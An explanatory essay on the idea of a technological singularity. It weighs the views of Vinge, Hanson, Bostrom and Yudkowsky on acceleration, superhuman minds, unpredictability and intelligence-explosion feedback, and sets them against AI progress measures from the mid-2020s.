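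A threshold matters more where some process depends on the time in question. An occupation that takes more than about 22 years to halve can shrink through retirements alone. If it halves in T years and T is shorter than that, the share of departures that come in mid-career is about

1 − T/22.5

That is a ninth of departures at 20 years and a third at 15. A new problem does begin at the threshold, but it is small at first, so people at the time might not notice they had crossed it.

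Human time scales can also shift. Life expectancy at birth is more than twice as high in the world today as among the !Kung and the Hadza. A change that takes 50 years therefore used to last longer than the average life and is now shorter than one, even though it happens no faster. The case for a threshold fails if the human time scale that defines it shifts along with the change, or if nothing behaves differently on either side of it.

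A crossing can also happen without acceleration. Sandberg describes a model, based on a sketch by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises in a straight line. Suppose machines start at zero and gain one point a year, and nearly all people score between 95 and 105. Machines then spend 95 years below almost everyone, pass through the human range in the next ten, and stay above it. This would look like a sudden leap to people who had ignored the machines' early progress.

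### A new kind of mind

Vinge did not think acceleration was enough for a singularity. He called superhumanity its essence, and thought von Neumann had been talking about normal progress. Without superhuman minds, he expected a surplus of technology that people would never properly absorb. In his 1998 replies he agreed with Bostrom that nanotechnology, building things molecule by molecule, would not bring about a singularity by itself. He expected progress to level off because people would be designing ever more complicated things with the same brains.

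Vinge's best argument against speed is the example of a dog's mind running very fast. It could live through a thousand years of experience in a short time, but he doubts that this would produce any human insight. He calls a human mind that merely runs faster "weak superhumanity". A strongly superhuman mind would differ from a human one about as deeply as a human mind differs from a dog's, although he finds it hard to say exactly how.

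Vinge (2005) therefore looked further back than farming for a precedent. He considered printing, agriculture, fire and the rise of humankind within the animal kingdom, and judged the last to be perhaps the closest analogy. Animals adapt mostly through natural selection, which tests each variation by whether the animals that carry it survive. People can imagine what would happen and discard bad ideas before trying them, so Vinge estimates that they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that simulated outcomes even faster would bring another change as large.

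The analogy supports a change of kind better than a change of speed. Yudkowsky notes in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog that people have been the most intelligent beings on the planet for the last hundred thousand years. Farming began only in the last 12,000 years. For about 3,300 generations before that, people lived by foraging, and Hanson estimates that world product doubled about every 224,000 years. The artefacts Perreault studied changed faster than animals' bodies, but only about six times as fast over a thousand years. The size of arrowheads and pots is a poor measure of problem-solving, but the rise of humankind did not immediately lead to rapid growth.

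In an exchange with Vinge in *Singularity*, Hanson (1998) makes a related objection. He takes Vinge to mean that progress speeds up when the processors doing the thinking run faster. But progress had sped up greatly over the previous hundred thousand years, though human brains ran no faster, and computers had become enormously faster over a century without speeding up economic growth much. Both facts are strong evidence against processor speed as the cause. They are much weaker evidence against Vinge's claim about kinds of mind, since none of those computers could do what a researcher does.

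Hanson's objection about timing is harder to answer. Most thoughtful people would accept that our descendants might become very hard to imagine over a billion years. Vinge thinks this could happen within a few years of the first superhuman machines, and his main support for that timing is the analogy to evolution. In 1998 he called very rapid change only a plausible side effect of superintelligence.

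### Three claims in one word

Sandberg credits Bostrom with separating, in 1998, three claims that people had been combining under the name "singularity". They are that change will become extremely fast (which Bostrom called verticality), that people will create superintelligence, and that nobody can predict what comes afterwards. Each claim could be true without the others, and in particular, change could be extremely fast and still be predictable.

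Fast change can be regular. The cost of computing halved every year or two for decades, and anyone who extended that trend would have predicted later costs fairly well. Change can also be slow and impossible to foresee. The first people who sowed wild wheat could not have imagined domestic crops, let alone cities.

Faster growth makes forecasts go wrong sooner. Suppose forecasters expect growth of 4% a year and are wrong by one percentage point. Their forecast of the economy's size will be off by a factor of two after 69 years. If they expect 40% and are wrong by ten points, it will be off by that much after only seven years. In both cases the economy will have doubled about four times by then. Growth ten times as fast shortens the time tenfold, but it does not create a date beyond which nobody can predict anything.

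Superintelligence is a better reason for unpredictability. Yudkowsky describes a strong form of the argument, in which nobody can predict where the chess computer Deep Blue will move without playing chess as well as it does. But a weak player can still predict that Deep Blue will win. By 1998 Vinge had retreated to defending the milder claim that superhuman progress would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances, though his intuition still favoured the stronger one. Hanson found the milder wording hard to object to.

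Yudkowsky's essay sorts believers in the singularity into three schools, which differ in what they think is new.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much will change | Technology follows smooth curves, so people can predict with fair precision when new inventions will arrive |
| Event horizon | Improving on human intelligence will make the future different in kind | Nobody can predict anything after that |
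| Intelligence explosion | More intelligent minds can make themselves more intelligent still | Each improvement triggers more than one further improvement of similar size |

The core claims support one another, but the strong claims conflict. For example, a forecast for the year 2099 that extends Moore's law past the arrival of superhuman AI contradicts the event horizon school, which considers that period unpredictable. It also assumes that superhuman designers would improve chips no faster than humans did.

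The intelligence explosion school has the clearest example of a difference in degree that becomes a difference in kind. If each improvement triggers k further ones of the same size, and k is below 1, the total is

1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k)

The total is 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99. Once k reaches 1, only physical constraints limit the total. This threshold doesn't depend on any human time scale, and crossing it is a real change of kind. But people could easily miss the crossing, because after 20 rounds, one initial improvement leads to 0.8 improvements per round if k is 0.99 and 1.2 if k is 1.01.

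Foresight Institute argues that such feedback produces exponential growth and never a true singularity. That is right if every round takes the same time, but growth is faster than exponential if the rounds also get shorter. A reliable measurement of k below 1 would be strong evidence against an explosion. Tadepalli's estimates for AI software fall on both sides of a similar threshold.

### Signs that a new kind of mind is arriving

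Foresight Institute also doubts that superhuman intelligence would be new, because people have been making themselves more intelligent throughout history. With a pencil and paper, for example, someone can multiply ten-digit numbers, which is very hard unaided. The example shows that "greater than human" needs a definition, but the person with the pencil still has to choose each step and notice any mistakes.

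Good's definition is stricter, because it requires a machine to surpass people at every intellectual activity. AI in 2026 does not meet it, but its abilities are too uneven to fit an ordinary tool either. DeepTech reported that Claude and a number theorist proved the Riemann hypothesis, yet in October OpenAI's agents still failed at more than half of the medium-length research tasks that staff gave them.

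In 2005, Vinge listed signs that would count against his forecast, among them large software projects failing, demand for hardware falling behind Moore's law, and software too weak to support radical hardware research. Demand for hardware, at least, has not fallen behind, as sales of AI computing power have grown much faster than Moore's law. In 1998, he had written that one sign in favour of his forecast would be the most effective research organisations no longer being short of the scientists and engineers they need. AI agents now do some of the work of scientists and engineers at OpenAI, but the company says humans are still central to it.

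Vinge also proposed a law, half in jest, that would explain a future in which the singularity never came. Under "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", the most a software system can achieve rises only with the logarithm of the hardware's power, so each doubling of the hardware adds the same fixed amount. Vinge admitted that he had not defined how to measure what software achieves, and the result depends on that choice. Since 2023, METR's task horizon has doubled about every 131 days, while the computing used to train leading models has doubled about every five months. AI has improved much faster than the law allows if achievement is measured in hours of human work. But its progress fits the law if achievement is measured in doublings of task length, because each doubling of computing has added a roughly fixed number of them.
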